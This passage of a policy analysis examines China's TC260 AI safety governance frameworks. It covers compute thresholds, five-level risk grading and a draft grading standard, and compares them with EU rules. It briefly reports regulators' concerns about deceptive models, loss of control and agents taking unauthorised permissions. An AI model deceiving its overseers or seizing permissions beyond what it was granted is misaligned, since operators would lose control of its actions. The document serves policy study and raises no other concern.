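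McGuire's doubt is about promises to other governments, however, and has little bearing on how China will regulate at home. Sheehan and Singer think the Framework's main audience is domestic. They think its role abroad is to lead by example, and don't see it as groundwork for any particular international agreement. Like version 2.0, version 3.0 came out at China's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Xi's trip to Washington followed less than two weeks later, and Concordia AI opened its 23 September brief with what the new Framework could reveal before the summit. But TC260 has published a version every September, so the timing is weak evidence that it wrote this one for the summit.

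A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave the sceptics another answer, that AI safety has risen much higher on Beijing's agenda, partly because the technology advanced and partly because groups within China pressed the issue, but that the government has not made up its mind. This reading seems the most plausible because it explains how TC260 could write about deceptive models while the foreign ministry rejected a slowdown, and why the 2025 national standard contains no test for the dangers in the Framework. Sheehan and Singer likewise judge that China gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both words and practice.

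Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. *Forum* found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as AI safety researchers abroad use the word. One possible clue was Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which could reflect a growing fear that AI systems will behave unpredictably because of how developers design them.

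The phrase is weaker evidence than it appears, because both terms come from TC260. "Secondary" and "derivative" are two translations of 衍生, and TC260 uses both in the English table of contents of version 3.0. The 13 inherent risks in version 1.0 included unexplainable algorithms and foreign export restrictions on chips, but none involved a model deceiving people. Xi could have borrowed the vocabulary without thinking about alignment.

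Version 3.0, published two months after the speech, is much clearer about model design. Under inherent risks, TC260 writes that inadequate safety alignment during training can leave a model unable to absorb the rules it is supposed to follow. This is close to what researchers abroad call an alignment problem, and it shows that the concern had reached the CAC's standards committee, regardless of what Xi meant in Shanghai.

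## How an AI application is graded, and whether capability or compute decides

### The threshold clause in version 1.0

TC260 came closest to setting a compute threshold in version 1.0 of its Framework. In section 5.1, it proposed registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems used in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection from design through maintenance.

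The clause has no number or unit and doesn't name an agency to keep the register. The English is also ambiguous. "Computing" capacity probably translates 算力, the usual Chinese term for computing power, which could mean the compute used to train a model or the compute available to run it. "Reasoning" probably translates 推理, which Chinese engineers also use for inference, or running a trained model. A developer couldn't tell from the clause whether to count operations, test the model's reasoning or do both.

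The clause was vague, but it covered more than the filing requirement does because it referred to AI systems in general. A company that kept a very capable model for its own staff might have had to register it.

In the rest of section 5.1, TC260 calls for grading systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and for testing them according to risk level. This repeats China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word. *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* (Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong, 2026) quotes the Initiative's passage, which calls for tests based on risk levels and for graded management but has no threshold. TC260 may have added the idea of a threshold itself in version 1.0.

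One other, weak hint that officials were thinking about compute comes from Laoyaoba's *如何知道一个人工智能系统是否会强大到构成了安全隐患* (2024), an article on a Chinese trade site. It said the government was considering measuring computing power to decide which AI systems need safeguards, but it gave no source and confused the total number of operations in a training run with operations per second.

The compute threshold doesn't clearly appear in later versions of the framework. SESEC described grading as one of the two biggest changes in version 2.0 but didn't mention compute. The three factors TC260 lists for grading risk in version 3.0 don't include training compute. The headings of that version's governance chapter include regulatory sandboxes but no register of powerful models. TC260 could still return to a compute threshold.

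### Three factors and five levels

Version 1.0 contained only the concept of grading, as SESEC put it. In version 2.0, TC260 named three factors for judging a risk: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. It also set five levels:

1. Low
2. Moderate
3. Considerable
4. Major
5. Extremely serious

In Chinese, the upper four have the same names that the country's emergency law uses for grading disasters and accidents.

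"Scale" here refers to how widely people use an application, whereas in the Western debate it usually refers to the size of a model or its training run. Model size does not affect this measure, so a small model with 200 million users would count as large-scale.

Level of intelligence (智能化水平) is the only factor that concerns the model itself. China Briefing explains the matching item in the later draft standard as the system's "degree of capability and autonomy". A system can have much of one and little of the other. A model that only answers questions could be very good at chemistry, while a much weaker one could have permission to move money between bank accounts. An assessor who has to combine capability and autonomy into a single level needs some rule for weighing them.

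TC260's draft practice guide *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (January 2026), which advises organisations on using AI safely, came no closer to such a rule. The guide makes level of intelligence one of the inputs to a grade, but its glossary, which covers agents, foundation models and data poisoning, does not define the term. The glossary defines a large model as one that generally has at least 100 million parameters. This threshold does not distinguish frontier AI, since OpenAI's first GPT model passed it in 2018, and no duty in the guide depends on it.

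The guide's tests don't measure intelligence either. They vary with what an application does:

- If it generates content, testers check whether safeguards stop illegal, misleading or inaccurate output.
- If it controls a physical device, they check that the device avoids unplanned collisions and doesn't shake violently or keep stalling.
- If it makes major decisions, they examine how explainable and transparent it is, whether its decisions hold up when someone interferes with the input, and whether it has backdoors.

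These are sensible checks on whether an application works safely, but they wouldn't measure whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen or carry out a long cyberattack, which is what a capability threshold depends on.

### The draft grading standard

In July 2026 TC260 turned the principles into a procedure for developers and operators of AI applications. Going by China Briefing's account of the draft grading standard, an assessor would:

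1. classify the application by scenario (such as finance or healthcare), by task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously) and by intelligence
2. identify its risks, with the help of lists covering cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics
3. judge how likely each risk is and how severe the harm would be
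4. choose one of the five levels, with the highest and strictest result deciding the overall grade
5. reassess the application as circumstances change

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that drafts treatment plans. The assessor might rate the risk of leaked patient records "considerable" and the risk of a dangerous prescription "major". The whole application is then rated "major". Averaging the ratings instead could hide a risk that might kill somebody among many minor ones.

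The strictest-result rule offers less protection against dangers that are catastrophic but unlikely. CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, had this problem when it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, according to AI Safety in China. It made loss of control a medium-to-low priority and ranked data leaks from chatbots higher because they are common, though not very severe.

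The draft standard uses two of CAICT's three variables and could produce the same ordering. Taking the highest grade wouldn't correct it, because the low likelihood has already lowered the grade for loss of control. A regulator worried about catastrophes could set a minimum grade for any risk above a certain severity, however unlikely. China Briefing describes only a "comprehensive assessment" of likelihood and severity, which appears to leave a lot to the assessor's judgment.

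The consultation's closing date is uncertain. China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 and notes that 14 months is unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* gives the same date. But the normal minimum for a Chinese national standard is sixty days, which would have ended on 13 September 2026. The matching day and month suggest that 2027 is a typo for 2026. If so, comments closed the day before TC260 released version 3.0, and the final standard could arrive much sooner than companies expect.

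### What a grade leads to

In version 3.0, TC260 sets out the principle that risk should be graded first and countermeasures then matched to it. In the corresponding principle in version 1.0, TC260 promised only "tailored preventive measures". A report on China National Radio's website also said that version 3.0 places more emphasis than earlier versions on fitting measures to risk levels. In the interview on 华侨网, law professor Wen Yuheng described this as a moving balance, in which safety requirements should rise where innovation turns out to be riskier and fall where it is less risky.

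The January practice guide has the most concrete version of this matching. TC260 asks each organisation that builds, deploys or runs an application to assess the maturity of its own safety work. That maturity level must be no lower than the application's grade. If a bank's application is graded level four and its software supplier is at level three, the supplier has to reach level four or the bank has to replace it.

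The guide tests whether a company is capable enough for the job, and none of its grades forbids a use. But planners must consider at the outset whether the application is necessary and reasonable, and plan for human takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. If the scenario, level of intelligence or scale changes significantly, the organisation repeats the safety tests, and it returns to the planning stage if its safety design no longer works. Switching to a much stronger model could therefore trigger new tests, although the guide doesn't define "significantly".

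All this is still draft guidance, and a company that ignored it would break no law. China Briefing suggests that the higher grades could later bring stricter filing, assessment or licensing, and advises companies to design products around a "target tier" now because changing a live product will cost more. Because a grade depends on more than the model, a company could aim for a lower one by adding human approval or limiting where it deploys the product.

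Sector rules are the most likely next step. Geopolitechs lists sector-specific classification and grading among the measures in version 2.0, and in July 2026 TC260 sought participants to draft application security documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. The list of organisations behind the January guide also suggests this, because it includes two of the largest state banks and data or information centres under the health, education and emergency ministries. These organisations mostly buy and use AI, so they have good reason to want grades for applications.

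### One model, three uses

Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 5×10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold and half the American one. It offers the model as a public chatbot, sells it to a utility to control part of the power grid, and has a version that only its own staff use. The grades below are illustrative guesses based on the factors in the Frameworks and the draft standard.

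| Use | What drives the grade | Likely Chinese grade | EU compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Generates content for millions of people | Moderate or considerable | Exceeded |
| Power-grid controller | Acts autonomously in critical infrastructure | Major or extremely serious | Exceeded |
| Internal use only | Few users, but perhaps wide permissions | Anything from low to major | Exceeded |

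Of the three, only the chatbot clearly needs filing and the tests in the Basic Requirements. Its grade could be higher than the table suggests if the assessor gave significant weight to weapons misuse, where the harm would be extreme even if the chance is small.

The grid controller has few users, but a mistake could black out a city. If the utility replaced its model with one trained on a hundredth of the compute, the new model would be far below the EU threshold, but the controller's Chinese grade would probably stay the same. The grade might even go up, because a weaker model may make more mistakes, making harm more likely. The EU would also treat the controller as high-risk if it served as a safety component in the electricity supply. European law thus has separate duties for powerful models and risky uses, while the draft Chinese grading standard covers only applications.

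Internal use is the hardest to grade. TC260's guide defines an AI application as the use of AI in some setting to achieve an intended result, so a model that the developer has trained but not yet used would arguably have no grade. Once staff use it to write code, it becomes an application, and the developer could grade it "low" because it has few users. But if it works as an agent with access to the company's servers, the warnings in version 3.0 about models taking unauthorised permissions are a reason for a much higher grade. The developer chooses the grade itself, and the filing rules don't require it to tell anyone.

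Under section 5.1 of version 1.0, the internal model might have been registered regardless of its use if TC260 had set the threshold low enough. The EU also presumes systemic risk based on the training run alone. It is less clear whether the resulting duties apply to a purely internal model, since the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

### The arguments over tiers

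DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) correctly observed that version 1.0 put risks into categories without ranking them, unlike the EU's AI Act, which has four levels. Section 5.1 did promise grades later, and version 2.0 supplied five levels, though Sheehan and Singer considered its rubric high-level. The July draft fills in some of the procedure. The biggest difference from the EU remains, which is that the EU's levels determine legal duties and its highest level means a ban.

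Some Chinese legal scholars want to close that gap. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, a law article on tiered governance, argues that China has the beginnings of the idea but no specific rules. It recommends a dedicated AI law that borrows from the EU, with duties and liability proportional to risk. Companies in a regulatory sandbox would get exemptions to leave room for innovation.

Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already drafted such a law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Their draft would require a licence for AI products and services on a "negative list" and a simpler filing for everything else. Either proposal needs legislation, because TC260 can define a grade but can't create a licensing system by publishing a recommended standard. China Briefing reports that China took a comprehensive AI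 law off its 2025 legislative agenda in favour of pilots, standards and targeted rules.

Guo and Feng, who write about schools, argue for grading by use. They want risk thresholds and entry requirements to differ between scenarios, because rules that are too early or too strict could stifle innovation, while late rules make risks harder and costlier to control. A threshold for the model wouldn't help a school distinguish a homework marker from a counselling tool.

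In *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, Jia Kun and colleagues (2026) say existing schemes for grading the risks of language models are fragmented. They propose three risk levels and assign them using an adapted version of DREAD, a method from computer security. The original DREAD scores a threat by its damage, how easily attackers can reproduce, exploit and discover it, and how many users it affects. Their method is more systematic than judging "level of intelligence" by eye. But DREAD was designed for flaws that attackers exploit, and it fits less well when the model itself might misbehave.

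In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, warns of an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident. Weng criticises existing work for treating AI like an ordinary social risk and neglecting its future effects, and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and redundancy so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. Worst-case planning would address the weakness in grading by likelihood, because an assessor couldn't dismiss a disaster merely for being improbable.

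The most prominent Chinese support for capability thresholds comes from an international paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). It called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and for governments to require registration of key information about frontier systems. Its co-authors included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and his Tsinghua colleagues Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan. The paper came out less than four months before version 1.0, which has a clause on registering systems above a threshold. The timing doesn't prove that the paper influenced the clause, but the paper shows that leading Chinese scientists and policy scholars publicly backed a similar idea.

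The case against compute thresholds is better documented in America. The Laoyaoba article reports that critics call the numbers arbitrary, and quotes the investor Ben Horowitz asking what happens if curing cancer takes a model of that size. A Chinese regulator would have a further reason to hesitate, because American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips and push them to get more capability out of less compute. A threshold copied from abroad could miss some of their most capable models, and a lower one would put extra duties on the companies that the government most wants to succeed.
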